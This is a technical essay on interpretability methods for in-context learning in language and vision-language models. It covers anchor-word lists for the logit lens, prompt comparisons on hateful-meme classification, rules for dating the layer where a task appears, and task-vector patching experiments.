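A longer list of anchor words collects more probability even when the model has not recognised the task. If each of Li and colleagues' words is one token and the model spreads its probability evenly, Shallow and Deep each get a 42 percent share, and Correct and Wrong get 8 percent each. A pie chart of the summed probabilities would then show task words with 83 percent of the output.

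Broad categories show a similar effect. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) adds up the probability of all tokens in a given script while a model translates from English. When the target was Nynorsk, a written form of Norwegian, the share of probability on Latin-alphabet tokens was about 50 percent throughout the first 15 layers, then rose to 94 percent by layer 19. The starting level probably reflects how many tokens use that alphabet, so only the rise is informative. Using lists of equal length reduces the problem. When the lists can't be equal, as with one right answer and many wrong ones, the researcher can divide each list's total probability by the number of tokens in it.

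Even lists of equal length can be unfair if one contains more common words. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, found that the top prediction in Pythia-6.9B, a text model, was one of the ten most frequent tokens more than 75 percent of the time in the first layer, compared with about 33 percent in the last. They used the tuned lens, which adds a trained correction at each layer, so the plain logit lens may not show the same early pattern. Still, a category that leads in the early layers on every prompt, whatever the task, may lead because its words are common.

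Models can also favour particular answers. Gupta and colleagues found that on film reviews, Pythia favoured "positive" on average until the last layer. If a model favoured "no", Correct would score higher than Wrong on harmless memes and lower on hateful ones. Averaging over a balanced set would make this bias look like guessing, but plotting harmless and hateful memes separately would reveal it.

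Matched control words help show whether a rise is specific. Wu and colleagues examined Llama-2's readings after commas in Python lists and found that "and" became probable in the middle layers. The model might simply have favoured short common words, so they also tracked "or" and "not", which scored lower. For memes, a control list might contain "funny", "political", "famous", "fictional" and "sarcastic", since each names another property that "yes" could have stood for. If these words rise as much as the Deep list, the model may have recognised only that the task is to judge memes.

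Controls can't correct for a word whose probability is always high. When Wu and colleagues looked for the grammatical role of the next name in a sentence, Llama-3 nearly always gave "agent", the doer of an action, the highest probability. They therefore subtracted each word's average probability at each layer. The word for the correct role then scored highest in all three groups of sentences.

A baseline without demonstrations applies the same idea to task recognition. Holtzman and colleagues divide an answer's probability after the full question by its probability after a short, uninformative prompt such as "the answer is:". On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, this raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model from 33.2 to 58.0 percent. It doesn't always help. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, accuracy fell from 57.6 to 53.5 percent. Applied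 to each layer of a vision-language model, the score becomes

$$r_l(C) = \log \frac{P_l(C \mid \text{demonstrations and query})}{P_l(C \mid \text{query alone})}$$

If the query meme makes "offensive" probable by itself, it does so with and without the demonstrations, and its effect mostly cancels out in the ratio. But ratios between tiny probabilities can be misleadingly large. A rise from 0.0001 to 0.001 percent is tenfold but hardly matters, so it's best to report the total anchor probability as well. Removing the demonstrations also shortens the prompt and removes the answer format, so demonstrations of a different task in the same layout make a stricter baseline.

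### Words already in the prompt

Li and colleagues' easier meme prompt includes the question "Is it hateful?", and "hateful" is one of their Deep words. When the probability of "hateful" rises, the model may have recognised the task, or it may only have copied the word from the prompt, as language models often do. This leakage affects any comparison between prompts that contain an anchor word and prompts that don't.

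One symptom is that the probability of "hateful" rises while those of "offensive" and "harmful", which the prompt doesn't contain, stay flat. The simplest remedy is to remove "hateful" from the Deep list for every version of the prompt. Another option is a control prompt that mentions hateful memes but asks for something else, such as the number of people in the picture. If the probability of "hateful" rises just as much there, it is poor evidence of task recognition.

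The answer categories leak into the prompt by design, because every demonstration contains "yes" or "no". A prompt with three "yes" examples and one "no" could raise the score for "yes" through copying alone. Balancing the answers and varying their order makes this less likely. Luo and colleagues' template does not leak the task word, since it contains only "Q:", "A:" and the examples.

### Lists chosen after seeing the results

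With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, some words will rise in the middle layers by chance. A researcher who picks the words that rise and then plots them will get a convincing curve. If the curve shrinks on new prompts, some of the chosen words probably rose by chance in the first set.

Looking at readings is still useful, and sometimes necessary, because no one would guess that "auf" stands for a colon. Choosing words on one set of prompts and reporting results on another avoids the bias this can introduce. Luo and colleagues divide each task's examples into 30 for validation and 100 for testing, and use this split to choose the best layer for transferring task vectors. The same split would work for choosing words. Recomputing the curve with each word left out in turn also helps, since one word may account for the whole rise in a category of five.

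### A word list for naming an animal's young

One of Luo and colleagues' tasks gives the model an animal and asks for the name of its young, such as "calf" for a dolphin. A first list, written before looking at any readings, might be:

| Category | Words | What a rise would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Task | baby, young, infant, newborn, juvenile | The model has identified the relation |
| Subject | animal, species, mammal, creature, wildlife | The model has only registered that the prompt is about animals |
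| Control | adult, female, male, parent, herd | The model is considering other facts about animals |
| Correct | calf (for a dolphin) | The model favours the right answer |
| Other answers | cub, foal, kitten, lamb, pup | The model has found the right kind of answer |

"Kid" is left out because it can mean either a child or a young goat, so it would fit both Task and Other answers. "Pup" is harder to place, but it goes under Other answers because it is the right answer for a seal, and it moves to Correct when the query shows one. This choice affects the results because "pup" was the most probable token at layer 18 when Luo and colleagues used text examples, and counting it as a task word would suggest that the model had recognised the task.

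The researcher should then look up each anchor word in the model's vocabulary, with and without a leading space, in lower case and capitalized, and in the plural where that makes sense. If the tokenizer splits "newborn" into "new" and "born", the researcher should replace it with a single-token word, or remove it and shorten the other lists to match, because "new" could begin many other words or phrases.

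The answers should also be checked for leakage, because a demonstration may already contain the right one. Dolphins, elephants and cows, for example, all have calves. Luo and colleagues report that giving the most common answer among the examples would score 18 percent on this task, compared with 0 percent on capitals. Using only demonstrations whose answers differ from the query's would remove this shortcut.

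The researcher can then run each query with demonstrations of the task, with no demonstrations, and with demonstrations that give animals' Latin names instead. The last run keeps the subject and layout but changes the relation. If the scores for "baby" and "young" rise in the first run but not in the other two, and the Control words stay low, that is fairly specific evidence of task recognition. If the Task words' scores rise just as much with Latin names, the rise is probably a response to animals in general.

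Any changes to the anchor list should be based on the 30 validation examples. The final plots should use the 100 test examples and show the Task total, the total anchor probability and the log-odds of Task against Control at each layer. The list should include both "baby" and "young". With image examples, "young" was the most probable token at layer 18 and "baby" was not in the top five, so scoring "baby" alone could have understated how well the model recognised the task from images.

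## Comparing prompts that make the task easier or harder to recognise

If Deep words have a 70 percent share at some layer, the model may have worked out the task from the demonstrations, but the share could also be high because the query meme is openly abusive or because the words are common. A second prompt that differs only in how clearly its demonstrations show the task can help separate these explanations, because anything the two prompts share should affect both readings. The experiments that introduced the in-context lens made such comparisons, but most of their prompts differed in more than one way.

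### Changing the questions or the responses

In March 2025, Li compared three versions of a prompt on visual question answering and image classification, using OpenFlamingo v2 and Qwen2-VL-7B. The Standard version has correct demonstrations. The Random version tests recognition by repeating one demonstration's question or response in all the others. The Dislocation version is meant to isolate learning by altering the questions or the responses with wording from image captioning, such as "describe the whole image".

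Task recognition had a larger advantage over task learning in Qwen2-VL than in OpenFlamingo. The questions mattered more than the responses. The scores appear only in plots.

The altered prompts don't separate recognition from learning very well. Copying one question into every demonstration can put "Is this a buggy or car?" before the answer "Vietnam", which is misleading evidence about the task. Dislocation is a bigger problem because it introduces a second task. A model that responds by describing the picture has recognised the wrong task, so a low score may reflect a failure of recognition rather than of learning. Pan and colleagues' abstract labels avoid this problem because they remove information about the task without suggesting another one.

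### What one prompt can show

Li also decoded the last position of Idefics2 at every layer for a single prompt with two demonstrations. Li inferred from the pie charts that recognition has two phases, in which the query's image and text first narrow the range of possible outputs, with some guidance from the instruction, and the demonstrations then refine it. The model did not seem to process the demonstrations in a fixed order, so Li suggested that they work as a group.

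The first phase is plausible. *VisiPruner* (2025) decoded the last position for ordinary questions about images and found task words fairly early: "number" at layer 10 for a question beginning "How many cars" and "type" at layer 7 for one beginning "What kind of". The wording of a question can therefore make a task word appear without demonstrations.

But a single prompt can't show whether a decoded word came from the query or the demonstrations. If an early layer decodes to "vehicle", the word could come from a boat in the query image or from a demonstration about a buggy. Testing Li's account takes at least four prompts, pairing each of two queries with each of two sets of demonstrations. If Li is right, the early readings should change with the query and the later ones with the demonstrations.

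Wang and Li found that multimodal models did about as well on image versions of a task as on text versions when the prompt had no demonstrations, but much worse on the image versions when it had a few. A model may therefore read the query well and still make poor use of the demonstrations, which is another reason to vary the two separately.

### The easier and harder meme prompts

*TACO*, which Li and colleagues presented at the EMNLP conference in November 2025, compares three versions of the HatefulMemes prompt. The queries are memes from the dataset's validation set, and the demonstrations are random memes from its training set.

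| Version | Text in each demonstration | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Easier | Caption, request to classify, "Is it hateful?" | yes / no |
| Standard | Caption, request to classify | yes / no |
| Harder | Caption, request to classify | foo / bar |

Li and colleagues report that adding the question greatly strengthened deep task recognition in the in-context lens. With "foo" and "bar", they saw a persistent lack of task awareness and concluded that the model was guessing at random. They published these readings only as pie charts averaged over OpenFlamingo v2-9B and Idefics2-8B. The charts don't show the total anchor probability or how much the readings varied between prompts.

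Performance followed the same order at every number of demonstrations tested, with the easier prompt highest, the standard prompt next and the harder prompt lowest. Removing the opening instruction generally lowered performance, but the easier prompt without the instruction still performed better than the standard prompt with it. These results, too, appear only as plots.

The only printed scores for the harder prompt come from a later test of three methods for choosing demonstrations. IQPR uses a provisional answer to the query to find similar examples, while Lever-LM and TACO are small trained models. The scores are ROC-AUC, the percent chance that a model rates a random hateful meme above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 50.

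| Method | Standard | Harder | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQPR | 73.62 | 68.31 | 5.31 |
| Lever-LM | 78.86 | 72.15 | 6.71 |
| TACO | 80.59 | 74.87 | 5.72 |

The drop is larger than the effect of moving or rewording the instruction. With TACO's demonstrations, moving the instruction to the middle or end of the prompt changed the score by less than 0.3 points, and rewriting it in another style lowered the score by at most about 2 points.

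However, all three harder-prompt scores are far above 50. They are averages over up to five models, some of them newer, so OpenFlamingo and Idefics2 could still have been guessing, but this is unlikely. With TACO's demonstrations, the two scored 75.09 and 73.68 on the standard prompt. If both had fallen to 50 on the harder prompt, the other three models would have had to improve by almost 7 points each to bring the average to 74.87, assuming that both averages cover the same models.

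The pie charts for the easier and harder prompts are based on randomly chosen demonstrations, which may have been less helpful. Even so, the scores show that models can learn something useful from memes labelled "foo" and "bar". If Deep words stay rare on such prompts, the readout may not capture what the model has learned.

Li and colleagues also applied the lens to the harder prompt with demonstrations from different selection methods. They found the clearest signs of task recognition with TACO's choices, but again reported this only in pie charts. An advantage of this comparison is that no version adds the word "hateful" to the prompt. But each method picks different memes with different captions, and some captions may by themselves make words like "offensive" appear in the readout.

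### Wrong labels, blurred images and changes to the query

Li and colleagues then damaged one part of the prompt at a time to see whether a clearer task could make up for the damage. They report performance for these tests but no layer-by-layer readouts.

The first test reversed 75 percent of the demonstration labels. In a prompt with four demonstrations, three therefore have the wrong answer, and the examples mostly indicate that "yes" means harmless. Performance fell, which suggests that the models were using how memes were paired with answers. Adding the question "Is it hateful?" fully restored performance.

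Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the task mapping matters more than the labels. A simpler explanation is that the added question gives "yes" its ordinary meaning, so the model can ignore the misleading examples. This is still task recognition in Pan and colleagues' sense, but the model gets the task from the added question rather than inferring it from the memes.

In the second test, they blurred the demonstration images. Performance fell again, and the added question made up for the loss. Blurring is a better test than removing the images because it keeps the prompt's structure. dos Santos and colleagues found that removing demonstration images hurt the base version of Idefics2, probably because it was trained on text interleaved with images and the new format was unfamiliar. LLaVA models and one version of InstructBLIP did better with captions alone. A drop after removing images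 may therefore come from the unfamiliar format rather than the missing visual information. Blurring is a mild test for memes, though, because each demonstration also gives the caption as text.

The third set of changes affected only the query. Adding the question to the query, or blurring its image, changed performance more than altering all the demonstrations did. Li and colleagues suggest that models analyse the query first and use knowledge from training to narrow down what the task could be, which is close to Li's earlier account.

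But both changes would have large effects even if the model ignored the query when working out the task. A model that has recognised the task still can't judge a meme it can't see, and a query that asks "Is it hateful?" can be answered without demonstrations. Layer readings could separate these effects from changes in task recognition. If blurring the query only hides the evidence, Deep words should keep their probability while Correct loses its lead over Wrong. If it also disrupts recognition, the probability of Deep words should fall too.

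### Other explanations for the pie charts

The easier prompt repeats "hateful" in every demonstration, so copying could explain why the Deep words rise on that prompt. The pie charts can't rule this out because they combine all five Deep words.

Some evidence suggests that mentioning a word has less effect than giving the model a goal. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes using linear probes, simple classifiers trained on hidden states, to predict whether an object in a picture was one the text referred to. The probes' accuracy rose from chance in the early layers to a peak in the middle to late layers when the text before the image set a task, but stayed at chance in every layer when the text only mentioned an object. However, those probes read visual tokens, and copying is a more obvious risk at the last position, where the model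 chooses its next word.

A hint with no anchor words, such as "Does this meme attack a group of people?", would rule out literal copying but not paraphrase. *VisiPruner*'s example of "number" after "How many cars" suggests that models readily turn a question into a word for what is being asked, so "attack" could lead to "offensive". Any hint is therefore a poor test of whether the model infers the task from examples, but it is more useful for checking the readout. If Deep words stay flat even when the prompt states the task, the researcher probably has the wrong words or a faulty implementation.

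The harder prompt has a different problem, because "foo" and "bar" replace the words that the Correct and Wrong categories track. Li and colleagues define these categories by the right answer and its opposite, but don't say whether they changed the anchor words to match the new labels. Either choice affects the other categories' shares.

The Deep share can change even when the probability of the Deep words stays the same. Suppose Deep and Shallow each have a probability of 2 percent on both prompts. On the standard prompt, "yes" and "no" together have 4 percent, so the Deep share is 25 percent. On the harder prompt, "foo" and "bar" together might have 16 percent, which would cut the Deep share to 10 percent. If the researcher instead kept tracking "yes" and "no" on the harder prompt, and they fell to 0.4 percent, the Deep share would rise to 45 percent.

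The new labels also make the task harder to learn, even for a model that has recognised it. A model might recognise that the examples separate hateful memes from harmless ones but fail to learn which group is labelled "foo". Pan and colleagues' results suggest that this difficulty is real, since smaller models did much worse with abstract labels than with random ones.

Shallow words like "category" and "label" are hard to interpret in all three versions because they may only reflect the classification request in every query.

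Averaging the two models can also hide differences between them. If Deep had a 60 percent share in Idefics2 and none in OpenFlamingo, the chart would show 30 percent, which matches neither model. The models process images differently, and their vocabularies differ, so an anchor word may be one token in one model and several in the other.

### What the matching order supports

The easier prompt ranked first on both performance and Deep words, and the harder prompt ranked last on both. This is weak evidence that the readout responds to something relevant to the task, because two unrelated rankings of three prompts would agree one time in six.

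The agreement also doesn't show that the recognition visible in the lens improved the answers. A prompt containing the question "Is it hateful?" would likely produce more hate-related words and better answers, even if those words played no part in reaching the answers. Li and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that they did not examine in depth how attention and hidden states capture and use task mappings.

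A stronger test would use only the standard prompts, which share the same wording, and check whether the model answers correctly more often when Deep words score higher. Researchers should check hateful and harmless queries separately, because an openly hateful meme could raise the Deep words' scores and also be easy to classify.

Li's earlier paper and *TACO* also report conflicting scores. For OpenFlamingo on VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, the earlier paper gives 49.52 percent with random demonstrations and 50.84 with visually similar ones. *TACO* reverses these two scores, as well as the Idefics2 scores of 53.77 and 54.97, so the labels are probably swapped in one of the papers. The order matters because *TACO* treats the poor result for visually similar demonstrations as a sign that they break up the shared task mapping. OpenFlamingo's score on HatefulMemes with random demonstrations,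 the setting used for the main lens readings, also differs, at 70.53 in the earlier paper and 64.75 in *TACO*.

Replication could settle some of these doubts, but no later study appears to have used the in-context lens. *Unveiling and Mitigating Shortcuts in Multimodal In-Context Learning* (Li, 2025) applies the idea of task mappings to shortcut learning. *TaskVICL* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a more recent paper on choosing demonstrations, also reads the last position at every layer, but it compares whole hidden states without decoding them into words.

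### Tracking right and wrong answers in text models

*Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) reports a tightly controlled comparison in text-only language models. The models were given demonstrations with either correct labels or consistently wrong ones. When the labels were wrong, every input from a given class had the same incorrect label, so the examples still followed a rule. The researchers applied the logit lens at each layer and measured how often it favoured the correct label.

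They used 14 text-classification datasets, including several on hate speech, and 11 models. To correct for a model's general preference for one label, they compared each label's probability with its median over the dataset. On a two-label task, a prediction counted as correct if the right label's probability was above its median. The same correction would suit the "yes" and "no" readings for memes.

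In the early layers, accuracy was similar with correct and wrong demonstrations. The two accuracies then diverged sharply, at about the same depth on almost every dataset for a given model. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, the split came between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. In Llama-2-7B, it came between layers 13 and 17.

Switching off the layers after layer 16 in GPT-J raised average accuracy with wrong labels from 37.4 to 47.7 percent and lowered accuracy with correct labels slightly, from 65.5 to 64.0 percent. Most of the effect came from attention heads. With wrong labels, accuracy was 47.6 percent when only the late heads were removed and 38.0 percent when only the late feed-forward networks were removed. Halawi and colleagues traced part of the problem to heads that attend to earlier labels and copy them.

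These results fit the distinction between recognition and learning. Before the split, the model can already favour the right label to some extent, regardless of how the examples pair inputs with labels. The pairing affects the answer only after the split. But the method tracks only the answers, so it can't show whether the model represents a concept such as "hateful" before producing one.

Halawi and colleagues also tested milder errors. With 40 demonstrations, GPT-J's accuracy was 28 points lower with consistently wrong labels than with correct ones, 15 points lower with random labels, and 12 points lower with half-correct labels. The type of error therefore matters when comparing studies. Li and colleagues' 75 percent reversal falls between the half-correct and consistently wrong conditions, and its effect probably depends on which examples remain correct.

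### A cleaner comparison

A better design for memes keeps the images, captions and wording the same and changes only which answers go with which memes. It needs four demonstration memes, one for each combination of two properties, such as whether the meme is hateful and whether it shows a person.

| Demonstration meme | Hate rule | Person rule | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful, with a person | yes | yes | yes |
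| Hateful, no person | yes | no | no |
| Harmless, with a person | no | yes | no |
| Harmless, no person | no | no | yes |

Each column gives one version of the prompt. All three versions contain the same memes and use each answer twice, and any two versions differ in only two answers. Under each rule, half of the shuffled answers are right, so they favour neither rule. The order of the memes should vary between runs so that a model that copies the last answer doesn't favour one version.

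The researcher then tracks Deep words and an equally long list of Person words, such as "person", "people" and "human", after checking both lists as before. The score at layer $l$ is the difference between two log-odds:

$$\Delta_l = \log\frac{P_l(\text{Deep} \mid \text{hate rule})}{P_l(\text{Person} \mid \text{hate rule})} - \log\frac{P_l(\text{Deep} \mid \text{person rule})}{P_l(\text{Person} \mid \text{person rule})}$$

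Suppose the Deep words have 4 percent and the Person words 1 percent under the hate rule, while the Deep words have 2 percent and the Person words 3 percent under the person rule. The score is then about 1.39 + 0.41 = 1.8. If the Deep words are high only because the query meme is abusive, they should be equally high under both rules, and the score will be close to zero. The shuffled version should fall between the other two.

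In this design, the researcher can also make the task harder to recognise without using "foo" and "bar", by replacing the two mixed memes so that both hateful memes show a person and neither harmless one does. The answers then fit both rules, so the demonstrations no longer show which one applies. The prompt still uses "yes" and "no", so Correct and Wrong keep their meaning.

A hint belongs in a separate pair of prompts. One version could add "Does this meme attack a group of people?" to the demonstrations, and the other "Does this meme show a group of people?" The two questions have the same length and differ in one word. If even this pair doesn't change the balance between Deep and Person words, we can conclude little about the model from a low score in the main comparison.

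HatefulMemes has no labels for which images show people, so someone would have to add them. NICO++ photographs are already labelled by both object and setting, so each image can be used for two tasks. Wang and colleagues used 1,080 of these images as queries and asked Qwen3-VL-4B about both. In one test, they changed the demonstrations' questions and answers to match the query's task but kept the same images in the same order. Average accuracy rose from 69.0 to 76.2 percent, so changing the demonstrated task can have a large effect on accuracy even when the images stay the same. However, their prompts state each task in words. To test whether the model recognises the task from examples, a researcher would leave out the question and use answers such as "dog" or "rock" to indicate whether the task is about objects or settings.

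Wang and colleagues estimated uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the query images, keeping both questions about an image together. This method would also work for the memes. All versions of the prompt for a given query would stay together, because a query that favours Deep words under one rule will probably favour them under the other.

The model's answers provide a final check. For a hateful query meme with no person in it, the correct answer is "yes" under the hate rule and "no" under the person rule. If the answers change with the rule but the score stays near zero, the model has learned the rule and the readout has failed to detect it. If neither changes, the model may not have learned the rule from four examples, and it would be worth testing more demonstrations before concluding that the lens failed.

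## Finding the layer at which the task appears

If demonstrations of a task make the words for that task more probable, a researcher still needs a rule for deciding at which layer the task appears, because the probability rises across layers. Sensible rules can give answers that differ by a quarter of the model's depth, so "the task appears at layer 16" means little unless the rule is also stated.

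### Rules for dating the onset

One common rule is to use the crossover, the first layer at which task words become more probable than the word that led in earlier layers. Wendler and colleagues found this pattern in Llama-2. When the model translates into Chinese, the probability of the English word rises sharply around the middle layer, then the Chinese word overtakes it and spikes in the last five layers. In Idefics2, the task words must overtake "auf", the early-layer readout at the colon.

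A crossover is easy to see on a plot, and converting probabilities to shares doesn't change the layer where it occurs. But it depends on both curves, so it can occur without the task word becoming more likely. For example, "auf" might fall from 60 percent to 0.01 percent while "capital" stays at 0.05 percent.

A threshold rule uses only the task words. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) used a threshold to find the layer at which text models' answers become readable. The right answer had to be the top word on more than 10 percent of prompts, because a bias towards common words can produce 1 to 3 percent alone. For task words, a better baseline is the same layer's readout without demonstrations. The rule can then require the readout with demonstrations to exceed that baseline by a set number of percentage points or by a set ratio.

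Some curves cross a threshold briefly and fall back. Gupta and colleagues recorded both the first and the last layer at which a word crossed a given rank, and found similar patterns either way. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) uses a stricter measure, the settling layer, the earliest layer from which the top word always matches the model's final choice.

The settling layer works for answers but not for task words, because the answer normally replaces them in later layers. Similarly, when the model in *Language Defaults Before Content* translated from English into Nynorsk, the probability of common English words rose from 1.2 percent at layer 16 to 47 percent at layer 22, then fell to 3 percent by layer 33. For a task word, the rule could instead require three layers in a row above the threshold.

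The layer at which the task appears also depends on the lens. When Billa switched to the tuned lens, answers became readable two to five layers earlier. The model may therefore hold the information before the plain logit lens shows it.

### One set of curves, four dates

The readings below are invented and cover every second layer of a 32-layer model. The task is naming capitals, and the fourth column gives the probability of the task words when the prompt has no demonstrations.

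| Layer | "Auf" | Task words | Task words, no demonstrations | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 12 | 50% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 14 | 30% | 2% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 16 | 9% | 7% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 18 | 2% | 12% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 1% | 25% | 2% | 2% |
| 22 | 0.5% | 30% | 2% | 6% |
| 24 | 0.2% | 20% | 2% | 15% |
| 26 | 0.1% | 10% | 1% | 35% |

Four reasonable rules give four different dates:

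| Rule for the task words | Onset | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|
| At least three times the no-demonstration reading | Layer 12 | 38% |
| At least 5 points above the no-demonstration reading | Layer 16 | 50% |
| More probable than "auf" | Layer 18 | 56% |
| At least half of their own peak | Layer 20 | 63% |

The ratio rule finds the earliest trace of the task, but at layer 12 that trace is only 0.4 percent of the probability, and the rule would be unreliable with few prompts. The half-peak rule is the least sensitive to noise, but the onset it gives can change for irrelevant reasons. If the peak at layer 22 were 60 percent instead of 30, the onset would shift from layer 20 to layer 22 even if every earlier reading stayed the same.

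The margin over the no-demonstration reading is usually the best default, because it ties the onset to the demonstrations and excludes tiny probabilities. The researcher should set the margin using validation prompts, then report how far the onset moves under the other rules. If the onset is later for image examples than for text examples under all four rules, that order is fairly secure, even though the exact layers are uncertain.

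Averaging over demonstration sets can also hide what happens on individual prompts. Suppose the task words jump from 0 to 30 percent at layer 14 for half of the sets and at layer 22 for the other half. The average rises to 15 percent at layer 14 and to 30 percent at layer 22. The onset is then layer 14 with a 10 percent threshold and layer 22 with a 20 percent threshold. The averaged curve also wrongly suggests that the model recognises the task in two steps.

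Finding the layer for each set separately and plotting the distribution would reveal the two groups. Some sets may never reach the threshold, and leaving them out would make recognition look more reliable than it is. If 30 of 100 sets never reach it, the researcher can count them as later than the last layer and still report a median for all 100.

### The three phases in Idefics2

Luo and colleagues (ICML 2025) provide the most detailed evidence on the layer at which the task appears in a vision-language model. They built six tasks, each in a text version and an image version. In the image version, a flag replaces the country's name, and a picture replaces the name of the animal or food. The answers are text in both versions, and neither states the task.

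Logit-lens readings at the last delimiter in Idefics2, taken with 100 sets of five examples, fall into three phases. On the capitals task, early layers commonly decoded to "auf", middle layers to words such as "headquarters", and late layers to city names such as "Rome". The input word dominated roughly the first 50 percent of the layers, the task word the next 40 percent, and the answer the last 10 percent. Idefics2 has 32 layers, so the task phase would run from about layer 17 to layer 29.

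The proportions were about the same for text and image examples. This is good evidence that the model goes through similar stages in both cases, since flags and country names have little in common as inputs.

The exact boundaries are less certain. Luo and colleagues give them as rough percentages without a formal rule, and only for capitals, although they also plot the other five tasks. Their curves compare only three tokens, so they don't show when the task word became probable among all the tokens in the vocabulary. The ambiguity in how they scaled the three probabilities matters less here, because both possible scalings rank the tokens in the same order on any single run.

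For all six tasks, they list the five most probable tokens at layer 18, early in the task phase:

| Task | Example | From text examples | From image examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | Greece: Athens | headquarters, cities, city, cidade, centro | headquarters, administr, cities, city, (symbol) |
| Currency | Italy: Euro | currency, currency, dollar, dollars, Currency | currency, (symbol), currency, undefined, dollars |
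| Latin name | Gray wolf: Canis lupus | species, genus, habitat, mamm, american | species, genus, mamm, spec, creature |
| Animal's young | Common dolphin: calf | pup, babies, baby, called, young | young, species, scriptstyle, animal, teenager |
| Food colour | Persimmon: orange | yellow, pink, green, purple, orange | green, yes, yellow, verd, yes |
| Food flavour | Strawberry: sweet | flavor, taste, mild, flav, tastes | yes, none, anger, cerca, vegetables |

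The top word is the same for text and images in the first three tasks, even though the word "headquarters" does not appear in a row of flags and city names. The image readings are noisier, especially for flavour. Luo and colleagues suggest that image examples require an extra step, since the model must recognise a flag or a fruit before it can work out the task.

The image readings could also be noisier because the task appears at a slightly later layer. Layer 18 is only about two layers past the boundary between the input and task phases, so a list for layer 22 or 24 might be cleaner.

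The lists also don't show what a single prompt typically produces. Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024) averaged the hidden states over many runs before decoding them, according to an earlier version of their paper, *Task Vectors are Cross-Modal*. Averaging keeps what the runs share and weakens what differs between them, such as the answer to a particular query, so readings from one prompt are probably messier.

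### Moving the task to another prompt

Reading a task word from a hidden state doesn't prove that the state can make the model perform the task. Researchers test this by patching, or copying a hidden state from one run into another. Luo and colleagues adapted the version that Hendel, Geva and Globerson developed in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023).

Suppose a text model's prompt is "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →". Hendel and colleagues save the hidden state at the last arrow after some layer. They then run "Corn →" alone, replace the state at its arrow with the saved one at the same layer, and run the remaining layers. If the model answers "Yellow", the saved state, which they call a task vector, must have carried the task, because the second prompt has no examples. The dummy query "Plum" keeps information about corn out of the vector.

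The experiments covered 18 tasks on LLaMA, GPT-J and Pythia models. Patching preserved about 80 to 90 percent of the accuracy of ordinary prompting with examples, while the same queries without examples or patching reached only 10 to 20 percent of that accuracy. The patched vector could also override other demonstrations. For example, when the prompt showed verbs changing to the past tense but the vector came from examples of "-ing" forms, the model gave the "-ing" form 95 percent of the time.

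Patching at an intermediate layer gave the highest accuracy. If the layer is too early, the state doesn't yet encode the task shown in the examples. Patching too late leaves the model few layers to work out the new answer, and the state may already contain the answer to the dummy query. The rise in accuracy before the peak therefore gives a second estimate of when the task forms. *From Compression to Expression* (2025) also found that task-vector accuracy increases over the layers in which the model extracts the task from the examples.

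In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), Todd, Li and colleagues built a similar vector from attention heads. They measured how much each head's average output helped the model recover the right answer when the examples had shuffled labels, then added up the outputs of the most effective heads (ten in GPT-J). Adding this function vector at layer 9 of GPT-J raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5 to 57.5 percent with no examples in the prompt. The effect fell sharply when they added the vector at late layers. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) extends this approach to models that take images.

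Both studies also decoded their vectors into words, but the words did not always match what the vectors made the model do. In LLaMA-13B, Hendel and colleagues found "English" and "translate" among the top 20 words for French-to-English translation. In GPT-J, the list for the same task began "other, name, the, true, is", yet the vector raised accuracy from 13 to 66 percent.

Todd and colleagues tested whether the decoded words were enough to explain the vectors' effect by building new vectors that reproduced the probabilities of each original vector's top 100 words. With the new vectors, accuracy fell from 83.2 to 58.1 percent for capitals and from 48.2 to 4.8 percent for antonyms. Much of what made the original vectors work was therefore not visible in their top words.

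### Patching from text and images

Luo and colleagues tested whether a task vector from text examples would work on an image. They saved the hidden state at the last delimiter, then patched it into a prompt that contained only a query image. They counted an answer as correct if its first token matched the label. The table gives Idefics2's accuracy on image queries, in percent. The second column shows how often the most common answer among the examples would have been right.

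| Task | Most common answer | Prompt with image examples | Patch from image examples | Patch from text examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 0 | 71 | 58 | 61 |
| Currency | 12 | 57 | 32 | 40 |
| Latin name | 0 | 43 | 40 | 48 |
| Animal's young | 18 | 12 | 3 | 62 |
| Food colour | 24 | 41 | 39 | 53 |
| Food flavour | 31 | 35 | 17 | 39 |
| Average | 14 | 43 | 31 | 51 |

With no examples and no patch, the average was 1 percent. Putting the text examples in the same prompt as the image query raised it to 18 percent. The model often named what the picture showed instead of doing the task, so for a flag it might give the country instead of its capital. Patching in the same text examples as a single vector raised the average to 51 percent, so the model had extracted the task from the examples but failed to apply it to the image.

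Luo and colleagues also conclude that text examples can work better than image examples, since patching from text averages 51 percent, compared with 43 percent for ordinary image prompting and 31 percent for patching from images. The advantage over image prompting depends entirely on the task of naming an animal's young. Without that task, patching from text averages 48 percent and image prompting 49 percent. The advantage over patching from images is more consistent, because text was ahead on all six tasks.

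### Readable words and working vectors

For text examples, the readings and the patching results agree fairly well. All six tasks decode to words for the task or its answers, and all six vectors beat the baseline of always giving the most common answer, though flavour does so by only 8 points. For image examples, the three tasks with the clearest task words, apart from naming an animal's young, also beat that baseline comfortably.

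When the task is to name an animal's young and the examples are images, the top word in the logit-lens readout is "young". This looks like successful recognition, but patching in the image vector scores only 3 percent. The text vector scores 62 percent on the same pictures, so the model can recognise the animals and name their young. The image vector also scores 4 percent when the query is an animal's name in text, so the query images are not the main problem. Ordinary prompting with image examples scores 12 percent, worse than always giving the most common answer.

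The model therefore doesn't perform the task correctly from images by either route. It may encode that the answers concern young animals without encoding that each answer should be a specific word such as "calf". Alternatively, "young" could be a candidate answer, which the scoring would count as wrong. In either case, including "young" in the anchor list would overstate how well the model recognized the task.

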